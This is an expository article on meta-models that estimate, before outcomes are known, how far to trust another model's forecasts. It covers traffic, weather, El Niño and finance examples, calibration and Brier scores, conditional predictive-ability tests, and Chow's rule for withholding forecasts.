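# Models that judge forecasting models, and the problem of who checks the checker

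## What it means to judge a forecast before the outcome is known

In forecasting, a meta-model estimates, before anyone knows the outcome, how far to trust a particular forecast made by another model, called the primary model. The primary model can be of any kind, such as a physics simulation, a neural network or a look-up table.

An early practical example is JamBayes, a traffic service in Seattle in the mid-2000s that forecast how long jams would last at 22 well-known bottlenecks. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2005) describes how each bottleneck was given a second model that predicted whether the service's current forecast would be accurate to within 15 minutes. When that looked unlikely, a question mark appeared over the forecast on the user's phone. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable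 Machine Learning* (2024) describes a similar system for weather, which flags doubtful forecasts as it makes them so that customers can get a notice to rely on other sources. In finance, this arrangement is called meta-labeling. One model predicts whether a price will go up or down, and another estimates whether that prediction is good enough to trade on. *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance* (2025) credits the concept to López de Prado.

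Grading a forecast after the event is fairly simple, because one can compare it with what happened. Before the event, the only evidence is the forecast, the data used to make it, and a record of how accurate earlier forecasts were in similar conditions. A meta-model has to work from that record, so its judgment depends heavily on which conditions count as similar.

### Average accuracy and the single forecast

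Take a primary model that makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts, say about whether a certain road will be jammed at five o'clock. It gets 700 of them right, so its average accuracy is 70%. Now add a meta-model that either accepts each forecast or flags it as doubtful, always before five o'clock. With invented but not unreasonable numbers, the result might be this:

| | Forecasts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
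|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 550 | 150 | 78.6% |
| Flagged | 300 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

A model with an average accuracy of 70% may be right 70% of the time in every kind of situation. It may also, as in this table, do fairly well on most days and no better than a coin toss on the flagged 30%, which contain half of all the errors. These two cases can't be told apart from the average alone.

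What does the user gain? The primary model is no better than before, and the 700 right answers are the same 700. The gain lies in knowing where to be careful, and its size depends on what an error costs. Suppose a right forecast earns the user one unit and a wrong one loses one unit. Acting on all 1,000 forecasts then brings in 700 − 300 = 400, and acting only on the accepted ones brings in 550 − 150 = 400, which is exactly the same. If a wrong forecast loses two units, acting on everything brings in 100 while acting on the accepted forecasts alone brings in 250. The flags pay when errors are expensive, or when the user has something better to do with a doubtful case, such as looking at a traffic camera. (Withholding the doubtful forecasts altogether is called abstention.)

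A meta-model estimates the reliability of a forecast, which is the probability that this particular forecast falls within a stated tolerance of the outcome. For JamBayes the tolerance was 15 minutes. A yes-or-no forecast needs no tolerance, so its reliability is just the probability that it is right. Meteorologists often use "reliability" to mean calibration, which is a different property.

The definition leaves unclear what a single forecast's probability of being right refers to, since the forecast turns out right or wrong only once. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability depends on a choice of which features of the situation to use. He gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped their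 patients differently could have arrived at another number.

The same is true of the 1,000 road forecasts. A flagged forecast has a 70% chance of being right as a member of the whole set and a 50% chance as a member of the flagged group. Both figures are correct for their groups. The smaller group is the better guide, since it reflects more of what sets this forecast apart, but the narrowing has to stop somewhere because a group of one has no frequency until the outcome is known.

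Averages of real results hide differences at least as large as those in the invented example. When Horvitz and colleagues tested JamBayes on the last quarter of 15 months of data, its forecasts of when a jam would clear were right about 77% of the time on average across bottlenecks, but accuracy at individual bottlenecks ranged from 65% to 87%. Bottleneck 12 was one of the two worst for these forecasts, yet forecasts of when a new jam would form there were right 98% of the time, the best result in the test. A driver who knew only an overall success rate would have trusted some forecasts too much and others too little.

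Weather forecasting has produced a bigger dispute on the same point. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI weather models with a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all land temperatures in 2020, every AI model but one had a smaller average error than the physics-based model at most forecast horizons. When heat, cold or wind broke the local record, the physics-based model did better at nearly every horizon. Such events are rare, so they barely affect the average error.

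Two papers from October 2026 dispute what this comparison shows. The AI models in it each output a single value, and their training pushes that value towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on a hundred similar days the temperature averages 30 °C, and on five of them it reaches 36 °C. If nothing beforehand distinguishes those five, forecasting 30 °C for every day gives the smallest possible squared error. Yet anyone who checks only those five days afterwards will find the forecast 6 °C too low each time. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object to selecting cases by their outcome for this reason. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, add that the comparison was not like for like, because the physics-based model produced a single simulated course of the weather,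 not an average.

Both groups then tested newer AI systems that output a range of possible outcomes, and found that they beat the physics-based ensemble (a set of simulations of the same weather with slight variations) on heat records in 2022. In the test by Wessel and colleagues, 39–45% of the record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI system WeatherNext 2.

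Zhang and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They ran a further test on cases chosen because the forecast, rather than the outcome, passed the old record, and the physics-based model stayed ahead. So their finding about those models does not rest on the choice of cases alone, though it clearly does not extend to AI forecasting in general. Nobody knows beforehand which days will break a record, so a meta-model has to sort forecasts by signs that are visible at the time. A test that sorts them by outcome does not measure how well it can do that.

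### Calibration and informativeness

A forecaster can also score well without knowing much. The 98% at bottleneck 12 may be partly due to the scoring rule, which counted any forecast of "an hour or more" as correct if the road stayed clear for over an hour. Roads often stay clear for many hours. Measuring how much a forecaster knows requires comparing the forecasts with the base rate, which is how often the event happens across all comparable cases.

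A forecaster who gives probabilities is calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows this with a well-known example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second only repeats the base rate, so anyone who already knows that it rains half the time learns nothing from the forecast. A forecast is informative if it predicts better than the base rate does. Höltgen explains the limitation by noting that calibration concerns how many of the events will occur and leaves open which ones.

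The usual way to catch the difference is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t}(c_s - a_s)^2$$

Here $c_s$ is the forecast for day $s$, and $a_s$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who knows the pattern scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If we put all days with the same forecast into one bin, the score splits into two parts, $B = K + R$. The calibration part $K$ is the average squared gap between a bin's forecast and the frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement part $R$ is the average variance inside the bins, which is zero when the days in each bin are all wet or all dry.

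Suppose another forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. Each bin contains only wet days or only dry days, so $R = 0$, but each forecast is off by 0.25, so $K = 1/16$ and the total is 0.0625. This forecaster is badly calibrated but still far more useful than the one who says 50%. Anyone who notices the pattern can correct the forecasts by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, but changing the 50% forecast to another number would not separate the wet days from the dry ones.

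Statisticians' other terms for the informative part include resolution and sharpness, which are not quite synonyms. Sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) explains, so it is easy to measure. Resolution depends on how the outcomes vary with the forecasts, so measuring it requires knowing the outcomes.

All of this applies to the meta-model in the running example, which is a forecaster too. It forecasts the event "the primary model is right", which has a base rate of 70%. A meta-model that attached 70% to all 1,000 forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but it would be useless. A meta-model that attaches 78.6% to the accepted forecasts and 50% to the flagged ones is also calibrated, and its score is about 0.193. This is 8% better, a smaller improvement than the contrast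 between 78.6% and 50% might suggest.

### Other things called a meta-model

Navrátil, Arnold and Elder (2020) define the setup in *Uncertainty Prediction for Deep Sequential Regression Using Meta Models*: a base model performs the main task, and a meta-model learns to predict the base model's errors. The meta-model in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) outputs the probability of a large error. The one in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) predicts where the coming error will rank among the primary model's errors on the same series. This rank orders forecasts from easy to hard but doesn't give the probability that a forecast is right.

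Several other tools are also called meta-models, or something similar. Suppose we want to forecast tomorrow's noon temperature in one town. Engineers use "metamodel" for a fast surrogate of a slow simulation, which takes the same inputs as the full weather simulation and returns nearly the same temperature in a fraction of the time. A model that combines forecasts takes, say, five temperatures from five sources and returns a single one. A model that selects a forecasting method takes a description of the data and returns the name of the method to use. The meta-model of Navrátil and colleagues takes an existing temperature forecast and adds an estimate of its error, such as "80% likely to be within two degrees", without changing the forecast.

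Judging forecasting models overlaps a little with selecting and combining them. Someone who has a meta-model for each of five forecasting methods can use the estimated reliabilities to pick one method or to weight all five. A meta-model is distinct because it learned to predict another model's error.

In machine learning, Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, also use "meta-model" for a model that predicts how another model's training will go, such as the error it will reach under given settings. Navrátil and colleagues note that meta-modeling also has a long history in "learning to learn", but they say this work is not comparable with theirs because it has a different objective.

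### Two difficulties

The meta-model is itself a forecaster, so it must be scored too, and accuracy alone is not enough. Suppose "accepted" means "this forecast will be right" and "flagged" means "this forecast will be wrong". The meta-model in the running example is then correct 550 + 150 = 700 times out of 1,000, but a rule that accepts every forecast is also correct 700 times. Horvitz and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to forecast surprising traffic. Surprises are rare, so a model that always predicts "no surprise" has high accuracy. They therefore looked at missed surprises and false alarms instead. Inácio and colleagues score their meta-model separately from the improvement in accuracy it gives the user, by checking how well its predicted ranking of errors matches the actual ranking.

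The other difficulty is that whatever does the scoring can also be questioned. Even the record of past weather is partly the product of a model, since it comes from reconstructions that combine observations with simulation. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-value forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the data set used as the truth could reverse the ranking of the weather models. Checking that data set would require another standard, which would itself need checking, and so on.

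## How a second model is trained to predict a forecast's failure

A meta-model learns from past forecasts whose outcomes are already in. For the five o'clock traffic forecasts of the running example, one could build it like this:

1. Train the primary model on traffic from 2021 to 2023.
2. Run it on every day of 2024 and keep the forecasts.
3. Compare each forecast with the outcome and label it right or wrong. If the forecast is a number, such as the length of a delay, record the size of the error or note whether it exceeded a tolerance.
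4. Pair each label with information that was available before five o'clock, such as the weather, the traffic at noon and the forecast itself. Fit the meta-model to predict the label from this information.
5. Run both models on 2025 and score the meta-model's judgments against the outcomes.

The primary model must not be trained on any days from 2024. A flexible model can fit its training days almost perfectly, so its errors on them are few and don't resemble the errors it will make later. A meta-model trained on those days would predict that nearly every forecast is right. The meta-model also needs days it wasn't trained on, for the same reason, so the first four steps don't use 2025. The drawback is that the primary model can't learn from the 2024 data, which could have improved it.

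Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, present a meta-model called Risk Advisor for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories. Risk Advisor learns from the errors a classifier makes on its own training data. They report that it predicted failures better than earlier methods did for many kinds of classifier. This approach can't work well for a classifier that made hardly any errors in training, because the meta-model then has little to learn from.

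### Deciding what counts as a failure

Someone has to decide how large an error makes a numerical forecast a failure. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* sets the line at the worst 10% of errors. Its method, MAST, works on large collections of monthly series, such as tourist arrivals. It holds back the last two years of each series and trains a forecasting model on the rest. The errors in the first held-back year provide the labels for a second model, whose inputs are 42 statistics that summarise the earlier part of a series, such as the strength of its trend. The last year is used for testing.

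The 10% cut-off makes failures rare, so MAST adds synthetic ones by interpolating between real failures. The scores below are AUC values, which give the chance that the meta-model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Collection | Number of series | AUC, real failures only | AUC, with synthetic failures |
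|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 1,428 | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| M4 | 48,000 | 0.566 | 0.713 |
| Tourism | 366 | 0.730 | 0.787 |

Without the synthetic cases, the meta-model did about as well as guessing on two of the three collections. This is a little odd for M4, where the worst 10% comes to about 4,800 real failures, which should be enough to learn from. The version without synthetic cases may have been badly tuned, in which case the table overstates how much they help. Raising the cut-off for failure also made the scores worse. The most extreme failures, which users would most want to know about, were the hardest to predict.

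### Access to the primary model's internals

Navrátil and colleagues write the arrangement as two functions:

$$\hat{y} = F_\varphi(x), \qquad \hat{z} = G_\gamma(\hat{y}, x, \varphi)$$

The primary model $F$ uses learned parameters $\varphi$ to turn inputs $x$ into a forecast $\hat{y}$. The meta-model $G$, which has its own parameters $\gamma$, computes an estimate $\hat{z}$ of the forecast's error from the forecast, the inputs and, where accessible, $\varphi$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, comparing it with $\hat{y}$ gives the actual error $z$. Training chooses the $\gamma$ that brings $\hat{z}$ as close as possible to $z$ on average.

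If $\varphi$ is inaccessible, the primary model is a black box. In the white-box setting, the meta-model can also use the primary model's internals, in practice the signals inside the network as it computes a forecast. One can also train both models together as a single network that minimises a weighted sum of the forecast's error and the meta-model's error in estimating it.

Navrátil and colleagues compared these settings on hourly traffic from a Minnesota interstate. They split the 48,204 hours chronologically into four blocks. They trained the primary model on the first 33,744 hours and used the three later blocks, of 4,820 hours each, for tuning, for setting the width of the error bands and for the final test. They penalised the meta-model when its band around a forecast was wider than necessary or too narrow to include the outcome. Compared with a band of constant width, joint training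 reduced the penalty by 59%, the white-box version by 55% and the black-box version by 1%.

The black-box version did much better on simulated oil production, where its reduction relative to the constant band was 30%, still less than the white-box version's 45%. When the test data came from a different part of the oil field than the training data, the black-box version's reduction fell to 13%, while the white-box version's was 44%.

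These results strongly support giving meta-models access to internals, at least for networks of this kind. They don't show that black-box meta-models can't work on traffic, because the black-box version in the experiment learned only from the inputs and the errors. The formal definition also allows a black-box meta-model to use the forecast.

The primary model's internals can help a meta-model even though they are computed from the same inputs. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) explain in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that the internals save the meta-model computation. A meta-model powerful enough to redo the primary model's calculations could derive the internals from the inputs, but a smaller one benefits from receiving them directly. No amount of computing can recover outside information, such as a human expert's opinion, from the inputs.

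### JamBayes

Horvitz and colleagues followed much the same procedure in 2005 for JamBayes, a Seattle traffic service with more than 2,500 users. To choose which roads to forecast, they built a tool that marked every stretch of highway congested for more than a chosen share of the time, and used it to pick out 22 bottlenecks. They then collected sensor readings, accident reports, weather data, and the dates of school days, holidays and big sports games.

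The primary model was a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to represent how variables depend on one another. A single network covered all 22 bottlenecks, so it could learn how a jam in one place affects the others. It forecast how long a jam would take to clear and how long a clear road would take to jam. Depending on the bottleneck, its forecasts of new jams were right 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 65% to 87% for its forecasts of clearing.

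The researchers built a second model, called a reliability model, for each bottleneck. They ran the network on a test set, labelled each forecast by whether it fell within the 15-minute tolerance, and trained the reliability model to predict that label from everything the system could observe at the time. They had expected this to be easier than the original task, since it's simpler to say whether a forecast will be close than to produce it. The reliability models did turn out simpler, depending on just a few variables, such as how long the jams at relevant bottlenecks had lasted and how far they stretched.

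The question mark appeared only if the reliability model for that bottleneck had a good overall record and its estimate for the current forecast fell below a threshold. The first condition is a sensible precaution, because a poor reliability model would put question marks in the wrong places.

Horvitz and colleagues report that for most bottlenecks, the reliability models predicted whether a forecast would succeed with higher accuracy than the primary model's average accuracy. This is the right comparison, since trusting every forecast would already match that average. But the paper gives no scores for the reliability models, so the size of the gain is unknown. Users reacted positively, though the researchers gathered their feedback informally. JamBayes shows that a public service can run a meta-model, but it is weak evidence of how much a meta-model helps.

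### A meta-model that weights El Niño forecasts

JamBayes added a warning without changing the forecast, but a recent climate system uses its meta-model to change the forecast itself. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (Groom, Bassetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which forecasts whether the tropical Pacific will be in its warm phase (El Niño), its cold phase (La Niña) or neither, up to 24 months ahead. For each month ahead, it averages the results of 50 small models trained on different parts of the data. Each model groups similar past states of the ocean and looks up what followed them.

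They ran the system as if forecasting from each month between January 2012 and December 2022. They used 50 models for each combination of the 132 starting months and 24 forecast distances, or 158,400 models in all. They labelled each model's forecast right or wrong and trained a meta-model to predict the label from 30 inputs. The inputs include how decisive the forecast is, whether it agrees with the same model's forecast for the month before, and how closely the current ocean state resembles the past states the model matched it with. Most of the inputs require access to the small models' internals.

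The system averages the forecasts, weighting each by the meta-model's estimate of its chance of being right. It leaves out forecasts with a chance below 50%. If that would leave none, it uses those with a chance of at least 5%. If all 50 forecasts fall below 5%, it goes back to the plain average, and the user can treat the result as doubtful.

The meta-model reached an AUC of 0.837, and Groom and colleagues report that the weighting improved the forecasts overall. Both results probably overstate its performance, because it learned from the same 2012–2022 forecasts that it then weighted, and random shuffling put forecasts of the same months into both the training data and the data used to check it. Even with the weighting, the system's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the International Research Institute for Climate and Society's established multi-model forecast.

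### If errors are predictable, why not correct them?

A meta-model that predicts when the primary model will be wrong seems to have learned something the primary model should have, which suggests fixing the primary model and dropping the second one. Horvitz and colleagues raised this point against their own method. They wrote that improving the primary model was a critical goal, and they had begun to try boosting, which trains further models on the cases the first one gets wrong.

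The answer depends on which aspect of the error is predictable. Let $e = y - \hat{y}$ be the error of a numerical forecast and $x$ the information available beforehand. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$E[e^2 \mid x] = \big(E[e \mid x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e \mid x)$$

The first part comes from a tendency to forecast too high or too low, and shifting the forecast removes it. The other part is scatter around the average error, which shifting can't reduce.

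Suppose a temperature forecast for a mountain valley is too high on clear winter nights, by 2 degrees half the time and by 4 degrees the other half. The average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, of which 9 comes from the average error of 3 degrees and 1 from the scatter around it. Subtracting 3 degrees from the forecast on those nights would remove the 9. On thundery afternoons, the same forecast is 4 degrees too high or 4 degrees too low, equally often, and nothing beforehand indicates which. The average squared error is 16, but the average error is zero, so there is no bias to correct. A meta-model can only predict that the forecast will be off by about 4 degrees, which is still useful to know.

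Finance has used models of error size for decades. Robert Engle's 1982 ARCH model and its extension, GARCH, use the size of recent errors to estimate the size of the next one, but not its direction. Navrátil and colleagues note that these models have been highly successful in analysing market volatility. But on the Minnesota traffic data, GARCH improved on the constant band by only 3%.

Even when a model can predict the direction of a forecast's error, correcting the forecast can be hard. Navrátil and colleagues trained a version of their meta-model that estimated errors above and below the forecast separately. It got the direction right 83.3% of the time on one data set and 91.1% on the other, but a simple correction based on its output made the forecasts worse. One possible reason is that the corrections were too large. Adding 3 degrees to a forecast that is 1 degree too low makes it 2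 degrees too high. A correction in the right direction helps only if it is smaller than twice the error. With the direction right in five cases out of six, a small enough correction should help on average, so this result looks like a failure of the simple method. Navrátil and colleagues leave the question open.

Yes-or-no forecasts are a special case, because knowing that one is wrong tells you the right answer. In the running example, 150 of the 300 flagged forecasts were right. If only 120 (40%) had been right, reversing all 300 would have made 180 right and raised the total number of correct forecasts from 670 to 730. So if a meta-model finds a group of yes-or-no forecasts that are right less than half the time, it is better to reverse them than to flag them. At exactly 50%, as in the original example, reversing gains nothing, so the flags are useful only as warnings.

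This trick doesn't work for forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. If the chances are 40% for El Niño, 35% for neutral and 25% for La Niña, a forecast of El Niño is probably wrong but is still the best single guess. JamBayes had a similar limitation, because its reliability model didn't estimate whether a forecast that missed by more than 15 minutes would be too early or too late.

### Primary models that give probabilities

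The objection is strongest against primary models that output a probability, since a probability already implies an estimate of its own error. An 80% forecast of rain has a squared error of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. If 80% is the correct chance, the expected error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In general it is $p(1-p)$ for a forecast $p$. A meta-model is only worth having if it can predict the error better than this formula does.

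Gollakota and colleagues prove that it can do so only if the primary model is miscalibrated within some group of cases that the meta-model is able to pick out. (Calibration within every group of a large family, and not just overall, goes by the name of multicalibration.) For squared error, a line of algebra shows why:

$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (1-2p)(y-p)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the amount by which the actual error exceeds the model's own estimate. The right side contains $y-p$, which is positive when it rains and negative when it doesn't. Anyone who can predict the left side can therefore predict whether $p$ is too low or too high, and correct it. The exception is a forecast of exactly 50%, where the squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains.

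For example, suppose a model forecasts an 80% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on 80 of them. The wind is westerly on 50 of the 100 days, and 45 of those are wet. Of the other 50 days, 35 are wet. A meta-model that takes the wind into account would predict a squared error of 0.10 on westerly days and 0.22 on the others, which is more accurate than the primary model's estimate of 0.16 for both. But by the same data, the forecasts should have been 90% and 70%. With those forecasts, the primary model's own error estimates become 0.09 and 0.21, which are exactly right, so the meta-model can't improve on them.

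The proof also quantifies the link between the two tasks. If a meta-model lowers the mean squared error of the error estimates by $\alpha$, there is a calibration failure of at least $\alpha/2$. Conversely, if there is a calibration failure of size $\beta$, measured with little weight on forecasts near 50%, a meta-model can lower that mean squared error by at least $\beta^2$. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the connection for cases where a forecast is simply right or wrong, as with yes-or-no forecasts.

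Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on credit-default and bank-marketing data, using six types of primary model. A meta-model could add more when the primary model was worse calibrated within subgroups of people. For primary models that were well calibrated overall, such as logistic regression and random forests, the meta-model added almost nothing, even within the subgroups.

So for probability forecasts the objection is largely correct, provided that both models have the same information and someone can change the primary model. But changing the primary model may not make it right more often. In the running example, it could absorb the meta-model by giving the accepted forecasts a probability of 78.6% and the flagged ones 50%. The user would then get the same warning from one model instead of two, but the forecasts would still be right 700 times out of 1,000.

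The proof also doesn't cover a model that outputs a single number with no estimate of its own error, like the primary model in the Minnesota traffic tests. In that case, a second model, or a second output of the same model, supplies the missing estimate.

### Where a separate model still makes sense

Many users can't change the primary model. A company may sell its forecasts without sharing the model, or retraining may cost too much. Risk Advisor is meant for this situation and needs only the classifier's training data and predictions. But companies often don't disclose their training data, and then users have to collect their own labelled cases.

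Users can still correct the output of a frozen model. The user of the valley temperature forecast, for example, can subtract 3 degrees without touching the model that produced it. Users can't improve the model itself from outside, but a meta-model can at least help to find the cause of its errors. Lahoti and colleagues designed Risk Advisor to separate three sources of error. If the classifier is too simple for the pattern in the data, they advise rebuilding it. If the new cases are unlike the training cases, they advise collecting more data. If the categories overlap, so that identical-looking cases belong to different ones, more data of the same kind won't help, and they advise abstaining from a prediction.

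A separate model also makes sense when it has information that the primary model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network that screens X-rays for a disease, trained on images from many hospitals. One of the hospitals may lack the computing power to retrain the network but have its patients' medical histories. The network could be perfectly calibrated for every group that can be defined from the images and still be systematically wrong about patients with a certain history. A small second model that uses the histories can detect these errors. It could also correct the forecast, so the extra information is a reason to use a second model, but not necessarily one that only gives warnings.

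Finally, the user may care about a different kind of error from the one the primary model was trained to minimise. A delivery model that minimises average squared error treats an hour early and an hour late as equally bad, but for a restaurant waiting for fish before the evening service, late is worse. If the primary model gives good probabilities for the possible arrival times, the restaurant can use them to calculate the risk that the fish will arrive too late. If it gives only a single time, a second model has to estimate that risk.

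### When it is predictable which of two forecasts will be better

Economists have a formal test for a closely related question. Earlier tests compared two forecasting methods by their average errors. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask whether information available today helps to predict which of the two will do better next time. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that it does not. In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) write it as

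$$E\big[L(Y_{t+1}, f_t) - L(Y_{t+1}, g_t) \,\big|\, \mathcal{F}_t\big] = 0$$

Here $f_t$ and $g_t$ are the two forecasts made at time $t$, $Y_{t+1}$ is the outcome, $L$ is the measure of loss the user cares about, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available at time $t$.

Suppose the economy grows in half of all months and shrinks in the other half. Forecast $f$ has the lower loss by one unit on average when the economy is growing, and $g$ has the lower loss by the same amount when it is shrinking. The average difference over all months is zero, so a test of averages would not favor either forecast. But using $f$ when the economy is growing and $g$ when it is shrinking lowers the average loss by half a unit a month compared with always using either one.

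To run the test, one picks a few signs that might matter, such as an indicator of recession or the latest difference in loss, and collects them in a vector $h_t$. Multiplying $h_t$ by the next difference in loss gives $Z_{t+1}$. If the signs carry no information, $Z$ should average out to about zero. The test statistic measures how far it is from zero, relative to its normal variation:

$$T = n\,\bar{Z}'\,\hat{\Omega}^{-1}\,\bar{Z}$$

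where $\bar{Z}$ is the average over $n$ forecasts and $\hat{\Omega}$ estimates the variance of $Z$. A large $T$ means that relative performance was predictable from these signs. A small $T$ means less, because the signs that matter may not have been among those chosen. Adding every sign one can think of is no solution, since irrelevant ones make the test less sensitive.

If the test rejects the hypothesis, Giacomini and White select a forecast by regressing past differences in loss on the signs, putting in today's signs, and choosing the method with the lower predicted loss. This regression is a small meta-model, although it predicts the difference in loss between two forecasts rather than the reliability of one.

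The hypothesis that two forecasts have the same conditional expected accuracy could hardly ever be true. With squared error, it holds only if the forecasts are identical or the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Two methods that re-estimate their parameters every month would have to meet one of these conditions each time. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis cannot hold when the methods use a rolling window of recent data, which is the set-up that Giacomini and White recommend for changing economies. If so, we learn little from rejecting it. It's more useful to ask how large the predicted differences in loss are, and whether using them to choose between the forecasts lowers the loss in later data.

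The test also doesn't detect cases that are hard for both methods. If $f$ and $g$ both miss badly in the first month of every recession, the difference between their losses can stay near zero while both losses rise sharply. A meta-model that flags such months can't recommend a better forecast, and the user has to decide whether to act on either one.

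## Deciding when to withhold a forecast

Whether to issue a forecast that has a 60% chance of being right depends on how bad an error would be compared with giving no forecast at all.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for this decision comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to a wrong reading, a refusal to read and a correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The usual version of the rule dates from his 1970 paper. Suppose a right forecast costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and withholding a forecast costs $d$. If a forecast has probability $p$ of being right, issuing it has an expected cost of $1-p$. This is no more than the cost of withholding it only if

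$$p \ge 1-d$$

In the running example, 78.6% of the 700 accepted forecasts were right, compared with 50% of the 300 flagged ones. With $d = 0.3$, the rule asks for at least 70%, so the user should issue the accepted forecasts and withhold the flagged ones. Issuing all 1,000 costs 300/1,000 = 0.30 per forecast. Withholding the flagged ones costs (150 + 300 × 0.3)/1,000 = 0.24. Other values of $d$ give different answers:

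| Cost of withholding, $d$ | Issue everything | Withhold the flagged forecasts | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

At $d = 0.5$ the gain vanishes, because issuing a flagged forecast and withholding it lead to the same average loss. When $d$ is below 0.214, the error rate among the accepted forecasts, withholding everything gives the lowest average loss. So this meta-model is useful only for values of $d$ between 0.214 and 0.5. It helps most at 0.3, where a user without it would do equally well by trusting every forecast or none.

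Real costs rarely arrive as a single number, but one can convert them. If $v$ stands for what each result is worth to the user, then

$$d = \frac{v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{withheld}}}{v_{\text{right}} - v_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a right forecast earns one unit, a wrong one loses one, and withholding earns nothing, then $d$ is 1/2. This is why acting only on the accepted forecasts earned the same 400 units as acting on all of them. If a wrong forecast loses two units, $d$ falls to 1/3, and withholding the flagged forecasts earns more than acting on all of them.

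The same rule works for numerical forecasts if we replace the chance of being wrong with the expected loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it for any measure of loss: withhold when the expected loss exceeds the penalty for withholding. The valley temperature forecast had an expected squared error of 16 on thundery afternoons and, after correction, 1 on clear winter nights. If the penalty for withholding equals a squared error of 9 (an error of 3 degrees), the forecaster should withhold the forecast on the thundery afternoons and issue it on the winter nights.

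Following the rule doesn't require precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with an abstention cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability exceeds 80%. Whether it is above 88% or above 96% doesn't change the decision. A badly calibrated meta-model can therefore still lead to the right decisions if it puts each forecast on the correct side of the threshold.

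Errors in the estimated probabilities matter when they move forecasts across the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a meta-model gives every traffic forecast a 75% chance of being right, but forecasts of a clear road are right 85% of the time and forecasts of a jam only 65%. With a threshold of 70%, the user would issue them all. Raising the threshold to 80% for jam forecasts alone would correctly withhold them, since their actual accuracy is below 70%. But someone first has to notice that the meta-model's probabilities are wrong, and that person could also correct them.

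### Coverage and risk

Often nobody can name the cost of withholding. How many wrong diagnoses are as bad as one hour of a specialist's time? Franc and colleagues give this difficulty, costs in different units, as the reason for two alternatives to Chow's approach. They use two quantities:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{forecasts issued}}{\text{all forecasts}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{total loss on issued forecasts}}{\text{forecasts issued}}$$

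One can set a maximum risk and issue as many forecasts as possible within it, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. In each case, one issues the forecasts whose expected loss is below some threshold, withholds those above it, and decides at random whether to issue any exactly at it.

For example, suppose the traffic service wants coverage of at least 80%. It should issue all 700 accepted forecasts and 100 of the flagged ones, chosen at random. About 600 of these 800 forecasts (550 + 50) will be right, so the risk is 25%. A service that instead wanted the highest coverage with a risk of at most 25% would issue the same 800 forecasts.

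Repeating the calculation at every coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The usual benchmark is an oracle, an imaginary judge that withholds every wrong forecast before any right one. For a primary model with overall accuracy $a$, the oracle's risk is zero up to a coverage of $a$. Beyond that, every added forecast is wrong, so the risk at coverage $c$ is $1 - a/c$.

| Coverage | Risk with the meta-model | Risk with the oracle |
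|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.4% | 0% |
| 70% | 21.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Lowering the coverage from 70% to 50% doesn't help here, because the meta-model can't tell the accepted forecasts apart.

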